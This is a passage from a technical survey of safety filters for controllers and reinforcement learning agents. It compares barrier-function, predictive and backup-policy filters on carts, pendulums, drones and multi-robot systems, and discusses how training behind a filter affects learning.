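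For many machines, the rate of change of the state is an affine function of the input. The barrier condition is then a single linear inequality in the input, and with linear input limits the filter is a quadratic program whose only unknowns are the current inputs. A machine with two inputs has two unknowns, whereas a 20-step plan for the same machine has 40. Without input limits, the filter needs no solver, because a formula gives the smallest change to u_L that satisfies the inequality.

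Finding h is much harder. Suppose the designer chooses h = 10 − p − v, which is the distance to the wall one step from now. At (5, 4), h is 1, so the state counts as safe. The next value of h will be −3 − u, so the filter needs u ≤ −3 to keep h nonnegative, but the strongest braking available is −1. This function would work for a cart with unlimited brakes. A valid function has to account for the input limits at every state in its set.

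Wang and colleagues note that there is no universal way to construct a barrier function. Designers exploit the structure of particular dynamics, search over polynomials or simulate a backup controller. Different valid barrier functions can give different safe sets for the same machine, often much smaller than the largest possible safe set.

### Three filters with the same safe set

The intervention rule matters even when the safe sets are identical. The table shows the inputs that three filters apply to the cart, starting from (5, 2), when the agent proposes +1 at every step. All three use the largest safe set, V ≥ 0:

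- The switching filter passes the command if the next state has V ≥ 0. Otherwise it applies the input that makes the next V as large as possible.
- The one-step set filter applies the closest input for which the next state has V ≥ 0.
- The barrier filter applies the closest input for which the next V is at least half the current V. This is a discrete-time barrier condition with h = V.

| Step | Switching filter | One-step set filter | Barrier filter |
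|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Sum of squared corrections | 16 | 12 | 11.0 |

The switching filter chatters between full braking and full acceleration. Designers can reduce the chattering by blending the two inputs near the boundary or by using V in a barrier filter. Hsu and colleagues point out that V is a valid barrier function if it is continuously differentiable.

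The one-step set filter is a predictive safety filter with N = 1 and the set V ≥ 0 as its terminal set. Any discrete-time barrier function h gives a predictive filter a terminal set, {h ≥ 0}. With a one-step horizon, that filter only requires the next h to be nonnegative, which is weaker than the barrier filter's limit on how fast h may fall. If the agent proposed 0 at (5, 2), the set filter would pass the command, but the barrier filter would brake at −0.5.

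The barrier filter corrects some safe commands, but it brakes earlier and more gently. Many barrier conditions also require h to rise whenever it is negative, which brings the system back into the set after a disturbance pushes it out. An ordinary predictive filter has no such mechanism, although predictive control barrier functions add one.

### What a longer horizon adds

A predictive filter's feasible set is an implicit safe set, because no formula or table describes it as one does the sets V ≥ 0 and h ≥ 0. An engineer can test any single state by solving the optimization, but cannot easily inspect the whole set before deployment. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues therefore consider reachability attractive for verifying safety-critical systems.

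A longer horizon enlarges the feasible set, even if the terminal set is a small barrier set. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues plotted the feasible sets of a pendulum for horizons of 2, 5 and 20 steps, and found that the set grew until it converged to the largest safe set.

The feasible set approaches the largest safe set only if the system can safely reach the terminal set from every state in the largest safe set, or at least from states arbitrarily close to each one. For example, the earlier robot can safely stand still at position −1, so that state belongs to the largest safe set. But the state is never in the feasible set, because the robot would have to cross the forbidden stretch to reach its terminal set.

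Designers can also run both kinds of filter on one machine. A predictive controller plans at a low rate, which gives the solver more time for each plan, and a barrier filter corrects the inputs at a high rate to keep the machine near the plan.

### The filters on one pendulum

Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues compared the methods on the inverted pendulum from the first section. The pendulum had to stay within 0.3 radians of upright and below 0.6 radians per second. Among the practical filters, the 20-step predictive filter changed the proposed torque least in total, and the 2-step version changed it most. The barrier filter avoided the chattering of the switching filters, but its safe set was noticeably smaller than the one from reachability. The differences between the practical filters were small compared with the gap to the near-ideal filter.

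The safe sets are not directly comparable. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues shrank the reachability set to V ≥ 0.02 to allow for numerical error, which is why the 20-step filter's set was larger than the reachability set. This would be impossible if both sets were exact. The barrier function was an ellipse with hand-picked dimensions, so its set may be small as much because of that choice as because of the method. The test used only one proposed signal. The 20-step filter also needed several orders of magnitude more computation while running than the barrier filter.

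### Simulating a fixed backup policy

A filter can avoid both the offline search for a large safe set and the online search for a plan if the designer supplies a backup policy, such as braking in lane. In the thesis *Applied Safety Critical Control*, Thomas Gurriet shows that a filter can get all the information it needs to enforce safety by simulating the system over a finite horizon under one stabilizing backup controller. Gurriet illustrates such filters on machines including a Segway, a quadrotor and a lower-body exoskeleton.

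Model predictive shielding, which Osbert Bastani developed for reinforcement learning, is the simplest version. The filter simulates one step of the agent's command followed by the backup policy. If the simulated path satisfies the constraints and ends in a terminal set that the backup policy keeps invariant, the filter passes the command. Otherwise it applies the backup policy, which it checked at an earlier step.

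A predictive filter with the same model, terminal set and horizon as shielding can pass every command that shielding passes, because the simulated path is a feasible plan. It can also pass some commands that shielding rejects. Suppose the cart's backup policy brakes at −0.5. At (5, 2), shielding rejects a command of 0, because braking at −0.5 from (7, 2) would take the cart to 10.5. The predictive filter finds the plan with full braking and passes the command. However, shielding needs only a simulation of known length and has no solver that might fail to converge.

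A backup control barrier function uses the same simulation of the backup policy from the current state. It defines h as the smallest margin along the simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal set. The filter then solves a quadratic program for the input closest to u_L that does not let any of these margins fall too quickly. It can therefore correct a command slightly, whereas shielding accepts the command or replaces it completely.

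Gatekeeper, by Devansh Agrawal, Ruichang Chen and Dimitra Panagou, also simulates the agent followed by the backup policy, but it tries many switching times to find the longest period the agent can stay in control before a safe switch to the backup. This helps when the backup is unavailable now but will be available later. For example, a car overtaking a truck cannot pull into the truck's lane until it has passed.

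### When each backup filter leaves the agent alone

*Backup-Based Safety Filters*, published in April 2026, compares the three methods by their inactive sets, the states in which each filter leaves the agent's command unchanged. The comparison assumes an exact model and no disturbances. All three filters use the same backup policy and terminal set, and the agent follows a fixed policy that the filters can simulate.

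Gatekeeper's inactive set contains that of model predictive shielding. Shielding tests a switch after one control step, and gatekeeper tests that switching time along with others, so gatekeeper accepts every command that shielding accepts.

The relation to the backup barrier function is slightly weaker. If the barrier filter is inactive at a state and at all nearby states in its safe set, the agent can keep control for a short time without leaving that set, and the backup policy works from wherever the system ends up. Gatekeeper therefore has a valid switching time. This short period may not exist at the edge of the barrier filter's inactive set, so the theorem covers only the interior. The theorem also does not fully cover the practical version of gatekeeper, which tests only whole control steps and could miss a switching time shorter than one step.

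The comparison includes two driving tasks, with five simulated runs each. In one, a robot had to get through a corridor while an obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup policy was to hide in a side pocket. In the other, a car with eight state variables drove along a clear lane, and its backup policy was to change to another lane.

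| | Backup barrier function | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor: steps with the agent's command unchanged | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Corridor: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Corridor: average computing time | 10.33 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms, or 1.30 ms in parallel |
| Highway: steps with the agent's command unchanged | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
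| Highway: average computing time | 27.90 ms | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms, or 2.97 ms in parallel |

In the corridor, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Gatekeeper let the robot leave the pocket once the simulation showed that it could safely switch to the backup policy later.

These tasks favour gatekeeper because neither needs an early switch to the backup. Panagou is also an author of both gatekeeper and the comparison. The percentages count a tiny correction by the barrier filter as a full intervention. Most importantly, gatekeeper simulated the agent for up to 10 seconds in the corridor and 6 seconds on the highway, whereas shielding requires only the next command. A filter cannot simulate a human driver in this way, and a learning agent may change its policy during that time.

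Gatekeeper's longer commitment also carries a risk that the tests did not measure. Shielding approves a step only if the backup policy would work immediately after it, whereas Gatekeeper may approve a path on which the backup will work only several seconds later. If the obstacle speeds up before then, the robot may have no safe response.

The comparison did not include a predictive safety filter. Such a filter could pass every command that gatekeeper passes if its horizon covered both the agent's part of the path and the backup. In the corridor, that horizon would be 22 seconds, or 220 steps of 0.1 seconds, several times longer than designers typically use.

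### Choosing between the methods

Wang and colleagues advise choosing a method mainly by the number of state variables and whether the designer has equations for the dynamics. For small systems with known equations, they recommend grid-based reachability when the designer wants the largest safe set, and an analytical barrier function when the filter must use little computation. For large systems, they prefer learned functions. The table compares the basic version of each method.

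| Method | Offline work | Online work | Model needed | Disturbances | Conservatism | Typical dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability on a grid | Compute V for the whole state space | Look up V and the best input | Equations of motion | Worst case within a bound, included in V | Only numerical error and any added margin | Up to about 6 state variables |
| Barrier function | Find h and check it against the input limits | Small program for the current input | Equations of motion, preferably affine in the input | Extra margin in the barrier condition | Depends on h, and some safe commands change | No fixed limit, but h is harder to find for large systems |
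| Predictive safety filter | Terminal set, plus error bounds if needed | Optimize an N-step plan | A model that the solver can optimize over | Stricter constraints along the plan | Usually falls as the horizon grows | Simulated with 12 for a drone and 16 for a linear system |
| Backup barrier function | Backup policy and terminal set | Simulate the policy and solve a quadratic program | A differentiable model, affine in the input | Not covered in the basic version | Depends on the backup policy | 4 and 8 in the 2026 comparison |
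| Model predictive shielding | Backup policy and terminal set | Simulate one path | A simulator | Not covered in the basic version, but reachable sets can add them | Depends on the backup policy | 4 and 8 in the 2026 comparison |
| Gatekeeper | Backup policy and terminal set | Simulate several paths | A simulator that includes the agent's policy | Not covered in the version compared | Never rejects a command that shielding accepts | 4 and 8 in the 2026 comparison |

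## Training a reinforcement learning agent behind the filter

Whichever filter a designer chooses, a learning agent will adapt to it, because the agent's rewards depend on the input the filter applies.

At (7, 2), the cart's filter replaces every proposal between −1 and 1 with −1, and the cart moves to (9, 1). An agent that proposes full acceleration there earns the same reward as one that proposes full braking, so it can't learn from its data to brake. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025).

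Aliasing can also stop an agent from improving. Many algorithms train two networks, a critic that estimates the future reward of each action and an actor that shifts its proposals in the direction that raises this estimate. At (5, 2), the filter with the longer horizon turns every proposal between 0 and 1 into 0. Suppose an input of −0.5 would earn the most reward there, but the actor proposes 0.6. Nearby proposals also become 0, so an accurate critic's estimate is flat around 0.6 and the actor's proposal stays there. The agent can still improve if random exploration produces some proposals below 0. An inaccurate critic may also help, because its estimate may not be flat.

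### Adding the filter only at deployment

A designer can avoid aliasing by training the agent in a simulator without the filter and adding the filter afterwards. However, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* that the filtered agent is not guaranteed to be optimal, even if the agent was optimal without the filter.

Suppose a machine has two inputs, a and b, and the reward is −(a − 2)² − 4(b − a)². An agent trained without a filter learns to propose a = 2 and b = 2. If a filter then limits a to 1, the closest safe input is a = 1 and b = 2, which gives a reward of −5. Lowering b to 1 as well would raise the reward to −1, but the agent had no reason to learn this without the filter. An agent that trains behind the filter can learn to lower b by trial and error.

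### Recording the proposed or the applied action

When an agent trains behind the filter, an on-policy algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's own actions, must store each reward with the action the policy proposed rather than the one the filter applied. The algorithm adjusts the probability of the actions the policy sampled, so if the policy sampled 0.8 and the filter applied 0, storing 0 would adjust the probability of the wrong action.

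Gros and colleagues proved that a policy that samples its actions at random can learn correctly behind the filter using an update based on the probability of the proposed action and the value of the applied one. On average, this update points in the right direction for the filtered policy.

Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they can store the action the filter applied and treat the filter as an expert. The critic then learns what each safe input does. However, it receives no data on unsafe proposals and may overestimate them, in which case the agent will keep proposing them.

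### Penalizing corrections

The most common remedy for aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

r − w‖u_L − u‖²,

where u is the applied input and w sets the weight. At (7, 2), with w = 1, a proposal of +1 now costs 4, a proposal of 0 costs 1 and a proposal of −1 costs nothing. A constant penalty for every intervention would be less informative, because proposals of +1 and −0.9 would cost the same.

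In principle, the penalty does not reduce the best achievable reward, because the agent can directly propose whatever input the filter would apply, and a standard filter passes that input unchanged. In practice, an agent that explores at random still incurs penalties. For example, if the best input is 0, at the edge of the safe range, and the proposals scatter evenly around it, half of them are penalized. The agent can reduce the penalty by staying further from the edge than it needs to.

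### Passing gradients through the optimization

The actor can instead include the filter as its last layer. The training algorithm then calculates how the applied input changes with the proposed input and multiplies the critic's gradient by this sensitivity. Gros and colleagues showed that training a deterministic policy requires this factor if the critic evaluates applied inputs.

The factor does not remove aliasing. At (5, 2), the applied input does not change when the proposal moves from 0.6 to 0.5, so the sensitivity is zero and the actor receives no gradient, however inaccurate the critic is. With several inputs, the gradient vanishes only in the directions that point straight out of the safe set.

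Markgraf and colleagues compared this approach with treating the filter as part of the environment. They proved that both approaches have the same maximum achievable reward if the safe actions at each state form a convex set. They then trained agents on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, steering a point past obstacles and managing a building's energy use. Their filters used safe sets instead of N-step plans.

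Treating the filter as part of the environment and passing gradients through it gave identical results with A2C, an algorithm that samples its actions, as expected from the theory. With TD3, whose policy is deterministic, the two approaches performed similarly on the pendulum, but treating the filter as part of the environment was clearly better on the other three tasks. Several runs that passed gradients through the filter failed to converge.

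Extra terms in the actor's objective fixed this. One penalizes the distance between the proposed and applied actions, which can bring a proposal to the edge of the safe set but no further. The other uses a second critic to predict future penalties, so it can also move proposals into the interior. On every task, at least one of these versions matched or beat an agent that treated the filter as part of the environment and received a penalty. But passing gradients through the filter took 3 to 12 times as much computing time, and the comparison includes only the best of four penalty weights for each method.

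The penalty improved A2C's final reward on three tasks and slightly reduced it on the obstacle course. The shortest route there passes close to the obstacles, so an agent that stays away from them takes longer.

### Alternatives to the closest safe action

Projection, which picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, is one of several ways to filter actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2023) compared it with replacement, which substitutes some other safe action, and masking, which lets the agent choose only from safe actions. Replacement performed best overall on a pendulum and a quadrotor, although it is simpler than projection.

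The differences between variants were sometimes small. In one set of results for the soft actor-critic algorithm, projection had an average reward of −0.08. Storing the applied action left this unchanged, and adding a penalty lowered it to −0.10. The standard deviations were 0.07 to 0.09, so these results do not favour any variant.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) maps the agent's output range onto the safe actions. At (5, 2), where the safe inputs run from −1 to 0, an output a between −1 and 1 could become (a − 1)/2. Each output then produces a different action, which should speed up learning. But the designer needs an explicit description of the safe actions at each state, which a predictive filter does not provide, and the mapping also changes outputs that were already safe.

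### A training study with a drone

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tested three changes to training with a predictive safety filter:

- The filter corrects the agent's actions during training.
- The agent pays a penalty proportional to the squared correction.
- Each episode starts from a state for which the filter can find a plan. If the optimization has no solution at a randomly chosen state, the program draws another.

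The agent used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common on-policy algorithm. Its first task was to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor with 12 state variables, along a figure-eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5 percent tighter than the path, so following the path exactly would break them. The filter planned 20 steps ahead at 50 steps per second. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting states.

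The table compares agents trained with all three changes to agents trained with none. Some agents in the second group received a fixed penalty for each constraint violation. The maximum reward is 250.

| Training | Reward with the filter | Reward after removing the filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
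| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

Agents trained without the filter lost reward when the designers added it, as the example with two inputs suggests. Training behind the filter raised the best filtered reward by only about 4 points over the best baseline, and results within each group varied by about 14 points. The reduction in violations is much clearer. The remaining violations (0.22 percent) occurred because the filter's state constraints were soft.

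The filtered agents also flew more smoothly. With a correction penalty of 1, their inputs changed less than half as fast as those of the agent trained without a filter or penalty. Penalties above 1 smoothed the flight further but reduced the reward.

For the second task, the agents trained in a more detailed simulator and then flew a real Crazyflie around a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. Over five flights each, the best filtered agent averaged 316.1 out of 375, compared with 263.5 for the plain baseline and 311.7 for a baseline with a violation penalty of 1. Adding a simple penalty to the baseline therefore gave most of the same improvement.

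Violations were more frequent during this training, occurring in 2.7 to 11.9 percent of steps for the filtered agents and 14.3 and 47.7 percent for the baselines. The simulator added random variations and noise. The largest model error that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had measured was 0.1267, but they used a bound of 0.0515 because the larger value came from outliers. None of the agents learned on the physical drone, so the flights show that the policies transfer to hardware, but not whether the filter would have kept real training safe.

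### Computing the safe actions before training

Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026) move the planning offline in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*. They use MPC to find which combinations of state and input are feasible, meaning the system can still satisfy every constraint afterwards. During training and deployment, a filter projects each input the agent proposes onto this set. For the cart, the set would contain the state (5, 2) with an input of 0 but not with an input of 1.

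The method was tested by training a deep reinforcement learning agent on a nonlinear laboratory machine with one degree of freedom. Reportedly, the agent explored successfully and its policy converged on the physical hardware. This is more direct evidence for safe learning on a real machine than the drone flights, but the machine was very simple.

Like lookup tables and reachability grids, the set may be hard to compute for machines with many state variables. The method also still has the aliasing problem, because it projects unsafe proposals onto the nearest safe ones.

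### Does filtering slow learning?

In the simulated drone study, agents trained with filtering and safe starting states passed a reward of 200 sooner than the baselines did. The plain baseline needed 2.5 times as many steps, and the fastest baseline with a violation penalty needed 1.8 times as many. Part of the gain came from the safe starting states, since the baselines often began in states where a violation was unavoidable.

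Each training step took about five times as long with the filter, 11.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3. Reaching a reward of 200 therefore took roughly twice as much computing time, even though it took fewer steps. In the more detailed simulator, the filter added only about 14 percent to the time per step. On a physical machine, where every step takes a fixed time, the number of steps matters most.

Other results are less favourable. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues trained a simulated car on a narrow road, and it learned slightly more slowly with their filter. UPSi, the filter based on neural-network ensembles, left the final reward about the same. In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning From MPC-Guidance to Learned Regulators*, Dawood reports that training with MPC-based protection converged faster and had no collisions, but that a fixed safety shield often hinders learning.

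*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that filtering need not lower the reward an agent can eventually reach, but this does not hold for every filter. At (5, 2), the cart's two-step filter always brakes fully, so an agent trained behind it can never coast there, even if coasting is part of the best safe policy. A filter that intervenes too often can therefore limit the final reward as well as slow learning.

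### Is the agent safe without the filter?

An agent trained behind a filter may be less safe once the filter is removed than an agent trained without one. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter from drone agents trained with small correction penalties, the reward fell from over 210 to 11.2 and 31.2, because the agents had learned to rely on the filter's corrections. Similarly, an agent that always proposes +1 for the cart at (7, 2) earns full reward during training but hits the wall on its first run without the filter.

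With a penalty of 10 or more, the drone kept its average reward but still violated the constraints. All the agents violated them without the filter, although larger penalties led to fewer violations.

Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* that a suitable penalty during training allows an optimal policy that is safe without the MPC-based guide. Their result applies to linear systems, and they illustrate it with a simulated linearized quadrotor. The proof concerns the optimal policy, which training may not reach.

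A record without interventions is not enough to justify removing the filter. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 steps without a correction. If the steps were independent, the true intervention rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent running at 50 steps per second would need the filter about once a minute.

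## Filters for several interacting agents

When two filtered machines share a space, the inputs that are safe for one depend on what the other does next. Their filters therefore cannot treat the surroundings as fixed or as moving predictably, the way a filter for a single machine can.

The direct solution is to treat all the agents as one system and filter their commands together. With M agents, each step of the plan has M times as many variables as for one agent. A solver that works backwards through the plan one step at a time needs about M³ times as many operations per iteration, or 216 times as many for six agents. The number of pairs that could collide also grows, from 15 for six agents to 276 for 24.

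A centralized safety filter requires one computer that commands every agent. Without one, the agents have to exchange plans. If some agents do not cooperate, the filter has to assume limits on what they might do.

### Why two vehicles cannot both replan freely

Suppose two carts move towards each other on one track. The first is at position 0, the second is at 9, and both have a speed of 2. They must stay at least 1 apart. Each has sent the other a plan to brake fully now, which would stop them at 3 and 6. Each then calculates that it has room to coast for one step before braking.

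| Who coasts first | First cart stops at | Second cart stops at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 6 | 3 apart |
| First cart only | 5 | 6 | 1 apart |
| Second cart only | 3 | 4 | 1 apart |
| Both | 5 | 4 | Collision |

Each cart's new plan is safe against the other cart's old plan, but the two new plans are unsafe together. After one step of coasting, even full braking by both carts cannot prevent a collision.

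One remedy is to let the agents replan in turn. Suppose every agent has announced a plan that ends at rest, and no two plans conflict. The first agent looks for a new plan that avoids all the others. Its old plan still avoids them, so a solution exists, and any plan it adopts is compatible with the rest. The next agent does the same against the updated plans. If the model is exact, every agent therefore always has a valid plan.

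When agents take turns, the first one can take all the spare room. For example, if the first cart coasts, the second has to brake fully. Taking turns is also slow. With ten agents and ten turns per second, each agent can change its plan only once a second, and in between it has to follow its stored plan whatever its policy proposes.

Each agent can instead announce a reserved region for every future step and replan at any time, as long as the new plan stays within those regions. If the first cart reserves the track up to 4 and the second reserves it from 5 onwards, both can replan at the same time. With N = 3, both filters brake at −0.5 if their agents request a higher speed, and the carts stop at 4 and 5.

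### Replacing a distance limit with a half-space

In two or three dimensions, the collision constraint is ‖p_i − p_j‖ ≥ d, where p_i and p_j are the agents' positions. This constraint is not convex, because a drone may pass another on either side but not through the middle. Many filters replace it with

z·(p_i − p_j) ≥ d,

where z is a fixed vector of length 1. The left side is never larger than the distance between the agents, so the new constraint guarantees the separation. It is also linear, so it fits in a quadratic program. The drawback is that the designer or an algorithm has to choose z, and hence the side on which the agents pass, before solving the problem.

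If agents know each other's current positions but not their plans, they can divide the space halfway between them. *MROPE* (Rosetti, Pichierri and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for drones that follow a moving target. Each drone runs its own predictive safety filter and stays on its side of a line through the midpoint between it and each neighbour.

The midpoint moves with the agents, which can invalidate an earlier plan. Suppose the first cart is at 0 with a speed of 1, and the second is at 7, approaching at a speed of 2. The midpoint is 3.5, so the first cart must stop at or before 3 and the second at or after 4. The second brakes fully, while the first can still accelerate by 0.5 and does. One step later they are at 1 and 5, and the new midpoint is 3. The first cart must now stop by 2.5, but even full braking takes it to 3. The earlier plans would still have kept the carts 1 apart.

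Rosetti and colleagues soften the constraints between drones beyond the next step, up to a fixed limit, which makes such failures less likely. They leave a proof of recursive feasibility to future work.

### A central filter for six drones

In *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2023), Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues trained a policy for a single drone that accounted for obstacles but not for other drones. This avoids a difficulty of training several agents together, which is that each agent's behaviour changes the problem the others are learning to solve. The designer can also add drones later without retraining.

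A central filter predicts each drone's path for the next ten steps of 0.1 seconds and uses these paths to choose the direction z for every pair. It then solves one quadratic program that minimizes the total squared correction over all drones and steps. An earlier version by members of the same group assumed everything was known exactly and kept each drone's filtered input constant over the horizon.

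The newer filter allows for normally distributed errors in motion and measurement. It limits the collision risk for each pair to 1 percent per plan. With 15 pairs, these risks could add up to 15 percent for a one-second plan, so the formal guarantee is weak for a flight lasting many seconds. However, the filter replans ten times a second, so it can correct errors long before a plan ends.

A terminal constraint keeps the drones out of states from which they could not avoid a collision. The calculation ignores noise beyond the horizon, so recursive feasibility is only approximate. The directions z also change with each new prediction, which can make an earlier plan infeasible, just as a moving midpoint can.

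Safaoui and colleagues flew six Crazyflie drones at the same height in a 3 by 3 metre area with seven obstacles. No drone collided under either the learned policy or a simple controller that ignored all obstacles. With the learned policy, setting up and solving each problem took 0.05 seconds on average and always less than 0.06, within the control period of 0.1 seconds.

In 100 simulations, the drones completed the task 99 times with the terminal constraint and 92 times without it. The failures included collisions and numerical problems in the solver. Safaoui and colleagues also timed the filter with up to 24 simulated agents and found only a moderate increase in computing time. For this test they reduced the agents' radius from 10 centimetres to 1 and lowered the noise, so it provides little evidence about flying 24 drones in a crowded space.

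When Rosetti and colleagues adapted this central filter for their task, its computation time grew much faster. With eight drones, it took nearly 400 milliseconds per step, well over their limit of 142, while their local filters took less than 40. The two studies used different solvers, and Rosetti and colleagues' own filter planned 35 steps ahead instead of ten, which may explain part of the difference.

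With the local filters, nearly all simulated missions with five drones succeeded when the target moved at up to 0.21 metres per second, but the success rate fell at higher speeds. Rosetti and colleagues attribute this to the drones not knowing their neighbours' future paths. They also flew four real drones without a collision, though a workstation did the computing and a single program processed the obstacles for the whole group.

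### Certifying coupled systems through neighbours

Agents can affect each other physically as well as by sharing space. Muntwiler, Wabersich and colleagues (2019), in *Distributed Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, extended the 2018 linear scheme to subsystems with the dynamics

x_i(k+1) = Σ_j A_ij x_j(k) + B_i u_i(k) + G_i w_i(k),

where A_ij describes how subsystem j affects subsystem i. Two subsystems are neighbours if one directly affects the other, like adjacent masses joined by a spring.

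As in the original scheme, feedback keeps the real state inside a tube around the plan. In its simplest form, the joint tube is

e_1ᵀP_1e_1 + … + e_MᵀP_Me_M ≤ 1,

where e_i is the difference between subsystem i's real and planned states. Each subsystem receives a share β_i of this total, and its own term may not exceed that share. A larger share lets it start its plan further from its measured state, which gives it more freedom to match its agent's command.

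Neighbouring subsystems can trade shares as long as the total does not grow. Because no subsystem has access to the total, Muntwiler and colleagues use a local rule. Each subsystem divides the change in its share equally among its neighbours, and the amounts that any one subsystem receives must add up to zero. The sum of these amounts over the network equals the total change, so the total change is also zero.

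The rule can be very restrictive. In a chain of nine masses, the first mass has only the second as a neighbour, so the second mass's share cannot change. By the same reasoning, the shares of the fourth, sixth and eighth masses cannot change either. The other five masses can shift shares among themselves only in one fixed proportion.

The terminal set also consists of one ellipsoid per subsystem. Each subsystem resizes its ellipsoid at every step using only its own state and its neighbours' states. To solve the joint problem, neighbours have to exchange measured states, planned states and changes in their shares. Muntwiler and colleagues do not specify which distributed algorithm to use.

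*Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses an operator-splitting method for a related problem. Each agent optimizes its own plan together with copies of its neighbours' plans. The agents compare copies, adjust them and solve again until they agree, which took 15 rounds on average. If each round of messages took 5 milliseconds, communication alone would take 75 milliseconds.

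Muntwiler and colleagues extend the 2018 scheme's guarantee of recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction to the whole network. Their theorem requires a stabilizing feedback law that uses only neighbours' states. It covers only linear systems with convex constraints, so it does not apply directly to drones that must avoid each other.

Their largest example was a simulated chain of nine masses with 18 state variables. The proposed controller would have pushed the second mass past its limit, and the filter prevented this without changing the eighth mass's motion. Over 20 starting positions, the filtered controller had a lower cost than a robust distributed MPC controller, and its median solver time was 35 percent shorter.

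### Shielding several agents

Model predictive shielding, which simulates a backup policy instead of optimizing a plan, can be wasteful with several agents. If one robot has to brake, a shield that treats the group as a single machine makes all of them brake. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, switch only the robots that need it:

1. The shield simulates one step in which every robot follows its learned policy, and then simulates all of them braking to rest.
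2. If some robots would collide, it switches those robots to braking for the first step and simulates again.
3. It repeats this until every robot is safe. If it gets stuck, it makes all the robots brake.

The repetition is necessary because braking can put another robot in danger. In one example with three robots, the middle one brakes for an obstacle, and the robot on its right would then hit it. The shield makes both of these robots brake and lets the third continue.

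The safety proof assumes an exact model and a shield that controls every robot. Under these assumptions, if all the robots could brake safely at the previous step, they still can, so the final option of braking them all always works. The search needs at most roughly one round per robot, whereas testing every combination would take more than a million simulations for 20 robots.

Zhang and colleagues ran 500 simulated episodes for each combination of three or four robots and three or four obstacles. With four of each, the learned policy alone kept a robot safe for a whole episode less than half the time, while both kinds of shield kept all the robots safe in every episode. Robots reached their goals far more often with the selective shield than with the one that stopped the whole group, in many cases about ten times as often. With the selective shield, teams of three robots reached their goals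 almost as often as they did under the unshielded policy, but teams of four did so much less often.

### Delayed messages, lost messages and new members

Exchanging plans works only if the agents agree on which plans are in force. If the first cart announces that it will coast but the message is lost, the second still expects it to stop at 3, so it coasts too and they collide. An agent should therefore keep its old plan until its neighbours confirm the new one. A confirmation can also be lost, so a neighbour that has sent one must stay clear of both the old and new plans until it learns which is in force. Lost messages then make the agents more cautious but do not endanger them.

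The same rule handles late messages, since an agent whose message is late keeps its old plan. Filters that use only current positions are more sensitive to delay. Rosetti and colleagues' simulated drones can move at 1.5 metres per second along each axis, so a position report 0.1 seconds old can be wrong by 15 centimetres, more than the drones' 10-centimetre radius.

If an agent stops communicating, the others can assume it is still following its last plan and treat the position where that plan ends as occupied. A new agent must find a plan compatible with all existing plans before it enters. In a platoon of cars, this may be impossible without briefly breaking a distance limit.

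Ohnemus and colleagues address this case with a distributed version of the predictive control barrier function. It requires the group's total slack to fall but lets one agent's slack rise, so a safe car can give up some of its distance to help another recover. When a car requests to join or leave, the group recalculates the affected terminal sets and solves the slack problem for the new arrangement. It accepts the request only if the predicted final state allows recovery and no car exceeds its permitted violation.

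The simulated platoons had up to 40 cars, more agents than in the drone and mass-chain studies. Two cars started in contact with the cars ahead, and every controller commanded full acceleration, but the platoon recovered a safe spacing. The estimated computing time stayed roughly constant as the platoon grew, assuming that all cars compute in parallel and messages take no time.

Ohnemus and colleagues ran a test with four miniature cars in which one approached the back of the platoon too fast to keep the required distance. The cars briefly broke their limits and then recovered. They used central solvers and switched off the admission check, so the test did not cover communication between cars or the joining procedure. The researchers leave network delays to future work.

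### Agents that do not share their plans

*Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) considers agents that see each other's current states but cannot exchange plans. According to the paper, combining multi-step planning with strong guarantees, such as recursive feasibility, remains difficult in this setting.

A filter can assume nothing about its neighbours except a speed limit, as in *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (2026). That filter checks for collisions over one control interval. This keeps the region each neighbour could reach small, but it does not ensure that a safe input will exist afterwards. The region grows quickly over a longer plan. A neighbour that can move at 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 6 metres of its starting position after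 three seconds, which may leave no feasible plan in a crowded space.

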